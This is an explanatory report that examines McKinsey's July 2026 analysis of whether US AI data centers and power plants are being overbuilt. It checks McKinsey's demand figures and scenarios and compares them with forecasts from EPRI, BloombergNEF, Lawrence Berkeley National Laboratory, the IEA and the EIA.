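# McKinsey's 2026 analysis of whether big tech is overbuilding AI infrastructure

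## What did McKinsey ask, and what did it conclude?

*Powering AI: How real is the risk of overbuilding?*, published by the consulting firm McKinsey & Company on July 31, 2026, examines whether the United States is building too many data centers for artificial intelligence and too many power plants to supply them. McKinsey's answer to both questions is "probably 'No'". It expects the country to run short of generating capacity by 2030, and it thinks power companies run more near-term risk of building too little than too much.

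Data centers are the large buildings full of computers where AI models train and run, and the biggest can draw as much electricity as a city. Their spread has ended a long lull for the power industry. McKinsey's *The Global Race to Power AI and Manufacturing is Accelerating in 2026* (2026), a slide deck for state energy officials, describes US power demand as growing for the first time in 20 years. It also lists "Is AI data center demand growth a bubble?" among the questions the firm hears most. By mid-2026, McKinsey wrote in *Data centers* that boards had doubted a year earlier that AI demand was permanent, but that clients had since come to believe it would last. This seems inconsistent with the opening of *Powering AI*, which reports that people everywhere are asking "Are we building too much power?"

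The American Public Power Association, the trade body of community-owned utilities, names the authors as Humayun Tai, Jesse Noffsinger and Sam DeFabrizio, with Raissa Dantas. They wrote for power-sector executives, who also hire McKinsey, and the article ends with advice to them. Tai leads the firm's energy and materials practice. His recent clients include a large US utility group and a European energy company that is building a global data center business, according to McKinsey's staff profile *Humayun Tai*. Noffsinger serves utilities, technology providers and investors, according to McKinsey's *Jesse Noffsinger*. Many of these clients gain if the construction boom continues, and McKinsey gains from advising them on it. These interests are a good reason to check the article's numbers, though they don't make the numbers wrong.

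*The CEO Shortlist* (2026), an August newsletter for executives from McKinsey, promoted the new research as "reassuring" in response to the worry that the rush to build data centers reflects "irrational exuberance". But the reassurance it offers is that power infrastructure is unlikely to lose its value if AI adoption turns out slow, which doesn't answer the worry about data centers.

### Two questions that can have different answers

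In this report, overbuilding means building capacity that cannot earn back its cost because demand is too low or arrives too late. Data centers are overbuilt if too few customers will pay for computing. Power plants can also sell electricity for uses other than AI, such as steelworks and homes, so they are overbuilt only if too few customers of any kind will pay for it.

An asset's lifespan matters as much as its use. McKinsey's slides put the technology industry's investment cycle at five to seven years, while many American coal plants are still running at nearly 65 years old. Three years without customers would use up a large part of the working life of a hall of AI chips, but only a small part of a gas plant's. A slump in AI could therefore ruin data center owners but only inconvenience power plant owners.

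Conversely, AI demand could hold up while a utility builds a plant for a campus that the developer then puts in another state. A power shortage also limits how many data centers can open, which protects the industry from overbuilding, except that chips bought before there is power to run them sit idle.

Overbuilding is different from a fall in share prices, though people call both a "bubble". If investors expect a company's AI revenue to triple and it only doubles, the shares may fall sharply even though all the company's data centers are full and covering their costs. A company can also have half-empty data centers and a high share price for a while. The two do affect each other, since builders who rely on borrowed money need willing lenders, and a market fall can stop a project halfway.

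### The argument in outline

McKinsey's reasoning runs in five steps.

1. Demand for AI computing will probably last. McKinsey points to its own survey of companies that use AI, to language models that keep improving, to investment that increasingly rests on signed contracts, and to the strength of the hyperscalers, the few companies (Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet, Meta) that run the largest fleets of data centers. Their capital spending grew about 50 percent a year from 2022 to 2026.
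2. Data centers will therefore account for about 75 percent of the growth in US power demand over the next decade.
3. The pile of requests to connect to the grid exaggerates that growth. It comes to nine times the demand McKinsey expects by 2030, because developers file several requests for one project or file for projects they hope to sell.
4. Supply falls short even of the realistic figure, by 30 to 55 gigawatts in 2030. A gigawatt (GW) is about the output of a large nuclear reactor.
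5. If AI disappointed, the new plants and power lines would find other users, partly because so many old coal plants are due to close. McKinsey contrasts them with the fiber-optic cables that telecom companies overbuilt in the early 2000s, which could only carry data.

If AI demand falls, power companies may be able to sell to other users, but that doesn't help the owner of an empty data center. McKinsey's "No" on data centers therefore depends almost entirely on the claim that AI demand will last, and the evidence for that claim is uneven. The hyperscalers' heavy spending is what's in question, so it supports the claim only if we trust these companies to judge their own demand. That trust may be reasonable, since they can see their orders. Their strong cash flow shows that they could survive a mistake, but not that they are avoiding one. Signed contracts are better evidence, though their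 value depends on the tenants' ability to honor them.

The article does not estimate how much AI services must earn to repay the cost of the buildings and chips. Its analysis of power is far more detailed and includes a state-by-state count of generating capacity. This emphasis is roughly what one would expect from energy consultants writing for energy companies, and it makes the "No" on power better supported than the "No" on data centers.

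Lovins (2025), an energy-efficiency specialist, had argued nearly the reverse a year earlier, calling AI's future electricity needs "wildly uncertain" and warning of a "12-figure overbuild", meaning hundreds of billions of dollars. Lovins recalled the US coal industry's 1999 claim that information technology would need half the nation's electricity by 2020, which was widely believed but badly wrong. Much of the disagreement is about efficiency. Lovins estimates that the technical efficiency of AI roughly quadruples each year, which could leave new power plants without customers. In its slides, McKinsey invokes the Jevons paradox, the observation that people often use more of a thing as it becomes cheaper to use, and assumes that extra demand for computing will offset the savings. Both outcomes have happened before, and the failure of the 1999 forecast does not settle which will happen with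 AI.

McKinsey includes several caveats. It calls the timing and extent of AI adoption "somewhat uncertain" and reports that many companies lack the talent or culture to use the technology well. More than half of 2025's new "unicorns", private startups worth over $1 billion, were AI companies, and several of the multibillion-dollar ones had no commercial product. Outside the hyperscalers, some AI companies and infrastructure firms are expanding fast with heavy debt or negative cash flow. Tighter credit, more expensive power, supply-chain problems and community opposition could all slow construction. Community opposition postponed 4 GW of projects in the first quarter of 2026.

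### How the press told it

The trade press emphasized different parts of the analysis. The American Public Power Association led with the risk of building too little, which McKinsey also stressed and which may appeal to the association's utility members. ITPro emphasized the doubt, with the headline *Analysts ponder whether big tech is 'overbuilding' as AI infrastructure projects accelerate* and a subheading that mentioned "uncertainty about future demand". Its article reported that a power shortage was likely but omitted McKinsey's answer to its own question, "probably 'No'". The phrase "big tech" also comes from ITPro. McKinsey refers to "players" in two supply chains, including many utilities and developers that are not big tech companies.

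Further down, ITPro erred in the other direction, attributing to McKinsey the observation that most organizations deploying AI are reporting good results. McKinsey's figures don't show that. The article draws on *The state of AI in 2025*, a survey by Singla, Sukharevsky and colleagues (2025), in which 39 percent of respondents credited AI with any effect on their organization's operating profit. Most of those put the effect below 5 percent of the total. In the next round, McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (2026), the share was 37 percent. ITPro's claim may come from the 64 percent of respondents in 2025 who said AI had helped innovation.

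*Powering AI* also states that 71 percent of organizations report negative outcomes from using AI, a figure ITPro left out. This is hard to reconcile with the 2025 survey, in which 51 percent reported at least one bad consequence, according to IDM's *McKinsey*, a trade-magazine summary. The two percentages probably measure different things, but neither supports the claim that most deployments are going well.

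### Who builds, and who rents

The industry sells "compute", which McKinsey's *What is a data center* defines as including the hardware, processors, memory, storage and energy that data centers need to operate. Several companies may be involved in turning bare land into a service such as a chatbot. Hyperscalers own many of their data centers and also rent space in other companies' data centers. Colocation companies own buildings where other businesses install their own servers. Neoclouds are newer companies that rent out AI chips, which they often borrow heavily to buy. Some developers secure a site and a claim on power in order to sell the project to a richer company that will build it.

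According to McKinsey's *Data centers*, the money comes from private equity and other private investors, utilities, manufacturers and the hyperscalers themselves. The source of the money matters because, if too much is built, whoever holds an asset without a paying customer takes the loss. One data center can involve a developer that owns the building, a neocloud that owns the chips and an AI company that has agreed to rent both. If the AI company fails, the developer and the neocloud are left with an overbuilt data center, even if each contract looked sensible when they signed it.

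### Getting a connection to the grid

A developer that wants a lot of power applies to the local utility. The utility, and in much of the country a regional grid operator too, studies whether existing lines, substations and power plants can handle the extra load. The developer and utility then agree on who pays for upgrades, and the developer waits for the work to be done. The list of pending applications is called the large-load queue. Developers submit duplicate requests because joining the queue often costs little compared with the value of a place near the front.

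A distant power plant can supply a data center only if transmission lines can carry the electricity there. Where there are too few lines, grid operators have to run expensive local plants instead of cheaper ones farther away. Such inefficiencies added $11.5 billion to costs in the United States in 2023, up 45 percent from the year before, according to Works in Progress' *Why American data centers can't plug in*. McKinsey notes that new high-voltage lines can take more than a decade to complete, so some developers build their own power plants on site.

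Utilities have responded with large-load tariffs, special terms that make speculative requests expensive. In Ohio, regulators let AEP Ohio charge new data centers for at least 85 percent of the electricity they sign up for, even if they use less, for up to 12 years. On June 18, 2026, the federal regulator, FERC, ordered the six regional grid operators under its authority to justify or reform their rules for connecting big users. Wilson and Li (2026), in *FERC Directs Grid Operators to Reform Procedures for Large Loads*, give the threshold for such users as 50 megawatts (0.05 gigawatts) at more than 69 kilovolts. The orders do not themselves change any tariff, according to Foley & Lardner's *FERC Issues Six Tailored “Show Cause” Orders to Accelerate Large Load Interconnection* (2026).

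### Power, energy and IT load

Power is the rate at which a machine uses electricity, and energy is the amount it uses over time. A data center that draws one gigawatt continuously for a year (8,760 hours) uses 8.76 terawatt-hours (TWh) of energy. Real data centers don't run at full power all year. McKinsey's slides convert at 6.29 TWh per gigawatt, which implies that data centers draw about 72 percent of their stated power on average. Some forecasters publish in gigawatts and others in terawatt-hours, so comparing them requires a conversion rate, and the choice of rate can make two forecasts look closer together or further apart than they are.

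The other distinction is between IT load, which is the power the computing equipment draws, and total power demand, which is all the power the data center needs, including cooling and other overheads. In McKinsey's analysis, about 84 GW of new IT load by 2030 corresponds to about 120 GW of new total demand, or 1.43 watts of supply for every watt of computing.

The article also gives a figure of 121 GW for 2030, which is the IT load of all US data centers that year, including those already running today. This is a different quantity from the 120 GW, which is the total power demand of the additions alone.

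## How did McKinsey arrive at its power figures?

The 121 GW and 120 GW figures both come from a model of US data centers that McKinsey ran to 2035 under three scenarios. In the accelerated-momentum scenario, companies take up AI faster than forecasters now expect, chips and algorithms grow more efficient, and the industry avoids supply shortages. The continued-momentum scenario, the middle one, extends present trends and allows for moderate bottlenecks in supply chains and infrastructure. In the constrained-growth scenario, adoption is slowed by supply shortages, stronger regulatory pressure, and public worries about data privacy and living near data centers.

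These are odd reasons for a low scenario, because most of them are obstacles to building, which make overbuilding less likely. As McKinsey describes them, none of the three scenarios is based on companies finishing the data centers and customers then deciding that AI isn't worth the price. The spread between the scenarios therefore probably understates the risk of overbuilding.

McKinsey also puts better chips and algorithms in the high scenario, consistent with its appeal to the Jevons paradox. It took a similar view in *The cost of compute*, its April 2025 forecast of worldwide spending on data centers. The Chinese AI company DeepSeek had reported cutting the cost of training a model about 18-fold, and of running one about 36-fold, compared with OpenAI's GPT-4o. McKinsey concluded from a "preliminary analysis" that extra experimentation and training across the industry would probably offset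 such savings. That may be right, and in the new article McKinsey does have efficient chips slowing the growth of power demand after 2030. But it describes no scenario in which efficiency leaves new power plants without customers, the outcome Lovins warned of.

### Why the scenarios barely differ before 2030

McKinsey calls the path of power demand "relatively certain in all scenarios through 2030". It bases this view on announced projects, developers' places in the queues for grid connections, and the disclosed capital plans of hyperscalers and other AI infrastructure companies. Long lead times make this evidence useful, because a campus that will open in 2029 probably already has a site and has requested power. McKinsey's *The next big shifts in AI workloads and hyperscaler strategies*, from December 2025, put the time needed to bring a data center to market at 36 months or longer in constrained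 regions such as northern Virginia, compared with 12 to 18 months in unconstrained markets in 2022.

Lead times limit how far demand can exceed the forecast, but they do much less to stop it from falling short, since a developer can cancel or postpone a project announced years earlier. The list of projects also leaves the total uncertain. Even the contracted and high-confidence projects add up to twice the demand McKinsey expects, so its forecast implies that about half of them will come online late or never. If 40 percent of them came online by 2030, the total would be about 96 GW instead of 120 GW, and if 60 percent did, it would be about 144 GW.

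McKinsey had described a much wider range of outcomes in December 2025. It expected the power used worldwide for inference, the running of trained models, to grow 35 percent a year and reach 93 GW in 2030. But it said efficient hardware, smaller models and delays in permits and grid connections could reduce growth to between 4 and 7 percent a year. At 7 percent, inference would need about 29 GW in 2030, and the total for all data centers worldwide would be about 155 GW instead of 219 GW. The projects that companies have announced since then may have narrowed this range, but they are weak evidence of how efficient AI will become.

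### Rebuilding the 2030 figures

McKinsey's text doesn't give the IT load for 2025, but it can be inferred from the growth rate of about 27 percent a year and the endpoint of 121 GW. Five years of growth at that rate multiply the load by 3.3, which implies about 37 GW in 2025. Subtracting the 84 GW of new IT load from 121 GW also gives 37 GW. The match suggests that McKinsey counts from 2025, because the same growth rate would give only about 75 GW of new load from a 2026 start and about 92 GW from a 2024 start.

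Outside estimates are similar. Gülen (2025), in *Data center power demand to triple by 2035*, reported that the energy research firm BloombergNEF puts current demand at 40 GW. S&P Global's *2026 US Data Centers and Energy Report* estimates that US data centers used 366 TWh in 2025, an average of 42 GW. Both figures are slightly above 37 GW, which is expected if they include overheads such as cooling.

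The table assumes that IT load grows from that base at a steady 27 percent a year. McKinsey's own projected growth rate may vary from year to year. The last column shows each year's added IT load multiplied by 1.43, McKinsey's ratio of total power demand to IT load.

| Year | IT load (GW) | IT load added (GW) | Total power demand added (GW) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 37 | | |
| 2026 | 47 | 10 | 14 |
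| 2027 | 59 | 13 | 18 |
| 2028 | 75 | 16 | 23 |
| 2029 | 95 | 20 | 29 |
| 2030 | 121 | 26 | 37 |

More than half of the new load arrives in 2029 and 2030, the years for which announced plans are least firm. If all of the growth came a year later, IT load in 2030 would be 95 GW, and the new data centers would need about 84 GW of supply instead of 120 GW. That difference of about 36 GW is within the range of the power shortfall McKinsey predicts for 2030. A one-year delay is small for a construction boom of this size, so "relatively certain" seems too strong even if AI demand holds up.

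The ratio of 1.43 also needs explaining. ServerNews' *Да вы стройте, стройте* (2026), a Russian report that draws on coverage in The Register, splits McKinsey's figure of 30 GW a year into about 20 GW for IT equipment and the rest for cooling, power distribution and resilience. Resilience means spare capacity that keeps a data center running when something fails. If McKinsey's total includes it, some of the 120 GW is power that the grid must hold ready but data centers will seldom draw. A utility would find this distinction very important when estimating how much electricity it will sell, though it would matter little when deciding how large a connection to build.

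McKinsey writes that the current pace of data center construction requires "almost 30 gigawatts" of power a year. But the 120 GW added from 2025 to 2030 averages only 24 GW a year, and on the steady path in the table, the yearly addition doesn't approach 30 GW until 2029. The 30 GW figure might describe projects under construction, many of which will open later, or it might be an average for the whole decade, which works out at about 31 GW a year. Either way, data centers opening in 2026 would add closer to 14 GW on this path, so the figure shouldn't be read as the demand they will add.

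### The sevenfold rise by 2035

In the continued-momentum scenario, McKinsey expects IT load to grow sevenfold by 2035, from 37 GW to about 256 GW. Growth would slow from 27 percent a year before 2030 to about 16 percent a year afterward. McKinsey expects this slowdown because demand for chips may reach saturation, adoption may slow, and owners will shift from building new data centers to replacing old chips with ones that do more computing per unit of power.

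The slowdown McKinsey describes after 2030 is only in percentage terms. IT load would rise by an average of 17 GW a year between 2025 and 2030 and by 27 GW a year between 2030 and 2035. With overheads included, the yearly addition to power demand would rise from 24 GW to about 39 GW, so the power industry would have to connect new data centers about 60 percent faster. "Sevenfold" could be rounded from anything between 6.5 and 7.5 times, or about 238 to 275 GW. Even the lower figure would require 23 GW of new IT load a year after 2030, which is more than the 17 GW a year in the earlier period.

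The forecast is least certain after 2030, when McKinsey acknowledges that its scenarios diverge. The owner of a gas plant that opens in 2030 depends more on those later years than on the earlier ones, which McKinsey calls relatively certain.

### The 150 GW in the low scenario

McKinsey writes that even with low data center demand, the power sector could add more than 150 GW of capacity by 2030 to supply IT load. That doesn't seem to fit its middle scenario, in which new data centers need only 120 GW. The low scenario can't require more than the middle one, so the two figures must count different things.

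The 150 GW may be power plant capacity, while the 120 GW is demand. A grid needs more than one gigawatt of plants for each gigawatt of demand, because plants break down and solar farms produce nothing at night. Alternatively, 150 GW may be the supply needed for all US data centers in 2030, including existing ones. In the middle scenario that total would be about 173 GW (121 GW times 1.43), so a low scenario somewhat above 150 GW would be unsurprising. This second explanation fits the arithmetic well, but "add" would then be the wrong word, since existing data centers already have power. Subtracting the roughly 52 GW they need would leave additions of about 100 GW.

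McKinsey uses the figure to concede that it is "reasonable" to fear stranded assets, which lose their value before their owners recover the cost. A utility executive judging the size of that risk would want to know whether it concerns 100 GW or 150 GW.

### What does the 75 percent measure?

McKinsey attributes 75 percent of US demand growth to data centers but doesn't specify whether that is a share of peak demand (the most power that customers draw at one time) or of the energy they use over a year. The two shares can differ a lot because data centers run day and night, while many other users don't. Suppose data centers add 75 GW to the peak, and other customers add 25 GW but use half as much energy per gigawatt. Data centers would then account for 75 percent of the growth in peak demand and 86 percent of the growth in energy use. If they instead accounted for 75 percent of the growth in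 energy use, their share of the growth in peak demand would be only 60 percent. The lower figure would be the relevant one for power companies, which build enough plants to meet the peak.

In September 2024, McKinsey's *How data centers and the energy sector can sate AI’s hunger* forecast that data centers would make up 30 to 40 percent of net new demand through 2030. McKinsey's *AI’s power binge*, a chart from the same research, shows data centers using 178 TWh in 2024, or 4.3 percent of US demand, and 606 TWh in 2030, or 11.7 percent. These figures imply that total US demand would rise from about 4,140 TWh to about 5,180 TWh. Data centers would account for 428 TWh of that increase of about 1,040 TWh, or 41 percent. This is close to the top of McKinsey's range, so the 30 to 40 percent was probably a share of energy.

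If the 75 percent is also a share of energy, McKinsey now expects much less growth in demand from other users. Its 2024 forecast had those users, such as factories, electric vehicles and hydrogen producers, adding about 100 TWh a year. The new forecast has data centers adding 219 GW of IT load by 2035, which is about 1,380 TWh before overheads at the conversion rate in McKinsey's slides. The remaining 25 percent, from other users, would be about 460 TWh over ten years, or 46 TWh a year. Applying the full ratio of 1.43 raises this to only about 66 TWh a year.

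The larger the data centers' share of growth in power demand, the less new demand there is from other customers. McKinsey's argument that those customers could take the power if AI disappoints then depends more on old plants closing. The article's national supply balance makes this problem harder to judge because it uses 120 GW as the total growth in demand by 2030, the same figure as for data centers alone. If data centers were 75 percent of growth in that period too, the total would be 160 GW.

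The 2024 estimate of 30 to 40 percent covers a period ending in 2030, while the 2026 estimate of 75 percent covers a decade, and the two may not use the same units. The increase therefore doesn't simply mean that AI's importance doubled. The International Energy Agency puts the share for the rest of this decade at about 50 percent, according to Axios' *Data centers dominate rising U.S. power demand growth* (2026).

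### How McKinsey's forecast has grown

McKinsey has raised its forecast for US data centers in 2030 twice in two years, the second time by much more than the first. World forecasts from 2025 use the same model name and similar units, so they are easy to confuse with the US ones.

| Published | What it covers | Starting point | 2030 | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | US data centers | 25 GW (2024) | over 80 GW | about 23% (energy) |
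| April 2025 | World data centers | 82 GW (2025) | 219 GW | 22% |
| April 2025 | World data centers, AI only | 44 GW (2025) | 156 GW | 29% (calculated) |
| December 2025 | US data centers | 30 GW or more (2025) | 90 GW or more | about 22% |
| July 2026 | US data centers, IT load | 37 GW (2025, inferred) | 121 GW | about 27% |

The three US rows are the best to compare. The 2030 figure rose by about 10 GW between September 2024 and December 2025, then by about 30 GW in the next seven months. Part of the second increase comes from a higher starting point, because 37 GW growing at the old rate of 22 percent a year would reach 99 GW in 2030. The remaining 22 GW comes from faster growth. This comparison assumes that the older figures also measure IT load. If they include cooling and other overheads, the comparable new figure is 173 GW, more than double the 2024 forecast.

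McKinsey was slow to revise its forecast. A McKinsey chart from August 2025, reproduced by the law firm White & Case (2025), still had data centers rising from 5.2 percent of US power demand in 2025 to 11.7 percent in 2030, the same as in the 2024 forecast. McKinsey's *Global Energy Perspective 2025* gave a share of 14 percent, according to Power Philippines' *McKinsey flags data center power surge amidst grid hardware bottlenecks* (2026). That figure also comes from a scenario called "continued momentum", but McKinsey's energy outlook and its data center model are separate pieces of work, so the shared name doesn't make their numbers interchangeable.

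The world forecast rose differently, with the top of an earlier range becoming the middle scenario. McKinsey's earlier analysis, *AI power*, gave a main range of 171 to 219 GW for 2030 and described growth of 27 percent a year, to 298 GW, as less likely but possible. By April 2025, 219 GW had become the middle scenario, and it remained so that December in McKinsey's *The future of AI workloads*. McKinsey now expects 27 percent annual growth in the United States, the rate it had earlier considered less likely for the world.

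McKinsey's new US forecast of 121 GW for 2030 is hard to reconcile with its older world forecast of 219 GW. In December 2025, McKinsey put the US share of the 2030 world total at about 41 percent. The new US figure would raise that share to 55 percent, and the United States would account for 84 GW of the 137 GW added worldwide after 2025. Either McKinsey expects construction to shift strongly toward the United States, or the world forecast is out of date. The second seems more likely, since the US forecast reflects spending plans that have grown since the world forecast came out.

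McKinsey's April 2025 scenarios for AI also show how uncertain it then thought the period to 2030 was. It estimated that the world would add 78 GW of AI capacity at a cost of $3.7 trillion in the low scenario, 125 GW for $5.2 trillion in the middle one and 205 GW for $7.9 trillion in the high one. These additions aren't directly comparable with the 84 GW for the United States, because they cover AI alone and include what the industry built during 2025, about 13 GW according to McKinsey's *Data center demands*. Without that year, the middle scenario adds 112 GW. The high scenario adds more than two and a half times as much capacity as the low one. Even allowing for the narrowing that is natural as 2030 gets closer, that is a much wider range than one would expect for a path that McKinsey called relatively certain 15 months later.

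The middle scenario works out to about $42 billion per gigawatt, most of it for chips and other computing hardware. *Projected 5 Year AI CapEx Spend Larger than Most Global Economies* (2025), a chart from the bank MUFG that reproduces McKinsey's method notes, puts the assumed cost of power generation and transmission at $2.2 to $3.2 billion per gigawatt, or 5 to 8 percent of the total. McKinsey also assumes that owners replace AI chips every four years. This probably explains why each extra gigawatt in the high scenario costs only about $34 billion, because some of the money in every scenario goes to replacing chips in existing data centers.

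McKinsey publishes too little of the model for an outsider to rerun it. The text of *Powering AI* contains no adoption rates, chip efficiencies or probabilities for the scenarios. For the April 2025 world forecast, McKinsey listed its sources as reports from the research firms Gartner and IDC, capital markets reports from the chipmaker Nvidia, and its own Data Center Demand Model. An outsider can check whether the published figures agree with one another, and for 2030 they mostly do, but that doesn't show whether 27 percent is the right growth rate.

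The revisions are some evidence that McKinsey's forecasts have tended to be too low. Its 2024 forecast implied about 30 GW in 2025, and the new one starts from 37 GW, although a change in how McKinsey counts could explain some of the gap. This supports its warning about building too few power plants, because utilities that planned around the 2024 forecast would now be behind. The revisions are much weaker evidence that AI companies are building the right number of data centers. McKinsey bases its forecast to 2030 largely on those companies' announcements, so the forecast rises when they plan to build more, whether or not their customers will pay for it.

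## How does the forecast compare with others?

McKinsey's forecast of 121 GW for 2030 is well within the range of other recent forecasts, which run from 56 GW to more than 180 GW. But its growth rate of 27 percent a year is higher than in any of the main alternatives, which reach at most about 23 percent. The totals don't show this difference because forecasters disagree about how much data center capacity the country already has.

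Three common ways to forecast data center power are adding up utilities' forecasts, counting data center projects, and working from chip sales. Each method tends to produce different errors. McKinsey relies mostly on projects and companies' spending plans.

### Adding up utilities' forecasts

Utilities and regional planners forecast how much power their customers will need and file the results with FERC. *Power Demand Forecasts Revised Up for Third Year Running* (Wilson, Meyer and colleagues, November 2025), the latest listed load growth report from the consulting firm Grid Strategies, adds up these forecasts. They show summer peak demand growing by 166 GW between 2025 and 2030, compared with 24 GW in the five-year forecasts from 2022. Data centers account for about 90 GW of the growth, or 55 percent. Manufacturing and other industry add about 30 GW, oil, gas and mining about 10 GW, and everything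 else, including electric vehicles and heating, about 30 GW. This split is approximate because utilities label their growth inconsistently.

Utilities forecast too much when they count projects that nobody will build, or assume that a data center will draw its full requested power as soon as it opens. London Economics International warns in *Uncertainty and upward bias are inherent in data center electricity demand projections* (2025), a study for the Southern Environmental Law Center, that other customers would probably pay for the excess. Wilson and colleagues think the 90 GW forecast is about 25 GW too high. They compare it with the investment bank TD Cowen's projection of 65 GW, which is based on chip shipments, and with about 60 GW of projects in a database run by the tracking firm Cleanview.

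Both benchmarks are less reliable than they appear. TD Cowen's projection dates from May 2024, well before the latest surge in construction plans. Cleanview's total covers only projects due to open before 2029, and may miss some of those. Utilities have also underestimated growth in demand. In 2022 they expected peak demand to grow by 18 GW by 2025, but Wilson and colleagues put the growth at about 25 GW.

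Wilson and colleagues' criticism of the utilities' energy forecasts is more convincing. A load factor is a customer's average power use divided by its peak use. The US system's load factor is about 60 percent, but the utilities' forecasts imply 96 percent for new demand, which would mean that new customers use close to their peak power all year. Dominion reported 82 percent for its large data centers in Virginia in 2024, and Duke Energy plans for 80 percent. Some of the difference may come from off-peak uses such as winter heating, which add energy without raising the summer peak. But some utilities appear to assume load factors of up to 100 percent for data centers, and Wilson and colleagues call this unrealistic.

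The 96 percent load factor is 1,394 TWh of extra annual energy use divided by the 1,454 TWh that 166 GW would use if it ran all year. In the same study, total electricity use rises from 4,335 to 5,591 TWh, an increase of 1,256 TWh, which would make the load factor 86 percent. Even 86 percent is hard to believe. If 90 GW of data centers ran at 80 percent, they would use 631 TWh, leaving 625 TWh for the other 76 GW of growth. Factories, cars and homes would then need a load factor of 94 percent.

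The utilities have probably overstated energy use more than peak demand. A utility that makes this mistake could build the right number of plants for the peak and still sell too little electricity to pay for them.

### Counting projects

EPRI, a nonprofit research institute for the power industry, sorts data center projects by how far along they are and assumes a share of each group will be running by 2030. EPRI's *Powering Intelligence 2026 FAQs* (2026) gives the shares for its three scenarios, and *Powering Intelligence*, by Blanford, Wilson and colleagues, gives the capacity at the two ends of the range. The Medium capacity below is an interpolation.

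| Scenario | Under construction | Advanced planning | Early planning | IT capacity in 2030 | Share of US electricity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | most | 25% | none | 56 GW | 9% |
| Medium | all | 75% | 10% | about 90 GW | 13% |
| High | all | all | 30% | 132 GW | 17% |

The starting point is 35 to 44 GW in 2024, when data centers used 4 to 5 percent of US electricity. McKinsey describes its 121 GW forecast as a continuation of present trends, but the figure is much closer to EPRI's High scenario than to its Medium one. EPRI published its scenarios in February 2026, and developers have announced many more projects since then, so the scenarios would probably be higher today.

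EPRI describes its new projections as about 60 percent higher than its 2024 projections, but the increase seems to be larger. EPRI's May 2024 range was 4.6 to 9.1 percent of US electricity in 2030, according to S&P Global (2024), so both ends have nearly doubled. The top of the range has risen from about 403 TWh, according to Energy Central, to 790 TWh. The 60 percent figure may come from a different comparison, such as one that adjusts for which data centers EPRI counts.

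BloombergNEF has raised its forecast even faster. In December 2025 it expected 106 GW of US data center capacity by 2035. In July, *Six Things to Know About BNEF’s New US Data Center Capacity Outlook* (2026) raised this to 194 GW, with 118 GW by 2030, mainly because developers had announced another 101 GW of projects in the meantime.

Such a forecast depends on how many projects developers finish. BloombergNEF applies past completion rates, which its co-author Mark Daly told Latitude Media could be "too generous" given the obstacles to construction. Companies that have never built a data center are behind 52 of the 100 largest projects. BloombergNEF also estimates that the grid has never connected more than 10 GW of new data centers in a year. At that pace, its forecast would require 48 GW of gas plants at the data centers by 2035.

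But BloombergNEF's most recent known error was an underestimate. Installed capacity reached 47 GW at the end of 2025, 16 percent more than the company had forecast, according to Utility Dive's *BNEF chip-based model pegs US data center demand at 207 GW by 2033* (2026). In Texas, capacity was 8.9 GW, compared with a forecast of 7.4 GW. Project counts can also be too low for later years because they leave out data centers that nobody has announced yet.

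BloombergNEF's forecast also complicates McKinsey's reassurance that demand rests on strong hyperscalers. It projects that hyperscalers' own data centers will reach 57 GW by 2035 and everyone else's will reach 138 GW. However, hyperscalers may rent much of that 138 GW.

### Counting chips

In *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (2026), Smith, Hubbard and colleagues at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, a US government research center, base their forecast on the equipment in use instead. They work out how many servers and chips are in use from estimated shipments, assuming that AI chips last five years. They multiply that number by the average power each server draws, then add storage, networking and cooling. In their main case, data centers use 649 TWh in 2030, or 11.8 percent of US electricity, up from 192 TWh in 2024. Their full range for 2030 is 521 to 843 TWh, or 9.5 to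 15.3 percent.

The 2030 total depends less on the number of chips than on how heavily they are used. If companies install 15 percent fewer AI chips, the total falls to 578 TWh. The main case assumes that AI servers answering users' requests run at 20 percent of their computing capability and draw 20 percent of their rated power when idle. Raising both figures to 30 percent increases the total to 782 TWh with the same equipment.

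Chip counts are uncertain because analysts often infer them from revenue and assumed prices. Orders indicate only the next six months to two years, and companies that design their own chips, such as Google and Amazon, rarely disclose how many they use. Counts for past years are uncertain too. The laboratory has lowered its estimates for recent years, mainly because analysts now report fewer AI chip shipments in 2023 and 2024.

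The International Energy Agency (IEA) used a similar method in early 2025 and projected that US data centers would use about 430 TWh in 2030. Smith and colleagues attribute the gap between this and their own forecast to different assumptions about shipments. In the later *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, the IEA projects that data centers worldwide will go from 485 TWh in 2025 to 950 TWh in 2030, close to its earlier projection. In *Electricity demand is set to grow strongly through 2030*, it expects US electricity demand to rise by nearly 2 percent a year, with data centers responsible for about half of the increase. That works out to about 220 TWh of new data center demand in five years, compared with the 457 TWh that Smith and colleagues expect in six.

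A forecast based on chip sales can also be too high because it doesn't account for whether the chips can be powered. BloombergNEF built a second scenario from expected chip sales, in which the United States adds 207 GW for AI by 2033, 63 GW more than in its project-based forecast. BloombergNEF treats the chip scenario as an upper bound and suggests that owners may replace chips sooner, send more of them abroad or buy fewer than analysts expect. Buying fewer would hurt chipmakers even if every data center were full.

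### The official long-term outlook

The US Energy Information Administration (EIA) projects far slower growth than any of these forecasters. EIA's *Data center server energy use grows across the commercial building stock* (2026) puts servers' electricity use at 446 to 818 TWh in 2050. At the conversion rate in McKinsey's slides, McKinsey's IT load would use about 761 TWh by 2030, nearly reaching the top of EIA's range 20 years earlier. EIA's high case already assumes that the number of AI servers grows exponentially until 2050 and that efficiency improves no faster than in the past, according to Utility Dive. However, EIA presents its cases as alternative futures rather than forecasts, which makes them a weaker basis for comparison.

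### The forecasts side by side

The table converts gigawatts of capacity to energy at McKinsey's rate of 6.29 TWh per gigawatt, and converts peak demand to energy using a load factor of 80 percent. McKinsey's energy figure leaves out cooling and other overheads.

| Forecaster | Published | Measure | Horizon | Data center forecast | Annual energy | Share of US growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
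| McKinsey | July 2026 | IT load | 2030 | 121 GW | 761 TWh (121 × 6.29) | 75%, over a decade |
| Wilson and colleagues | Nov. 2025 | Peak demand | 2030 | 90 GW added | 631 TWh added (90 × 8.76 × 0.8) | 55% |
| EPRI | Feb. 2026 | IT capacity, energy | 2030 | 56–132 GW | 380–790 TWh | about 40–60% (calculated) |
| BloombergNEF | July 2026 | Installed capacity | 2030 | 118 GW | 742 TWh (118 × 6.29) | – |
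| Smith and colleagues | June 2026 | Energy | 2030 | 148 GW of grid connections | 649 TWh | 33% |
| IEA | 2026 | Energy | 2030 | – | about 220 TWh added | about 50% |
| EIA | May 2026 | Energy, servers only | 2050 | – | 446–818 TWh | – |

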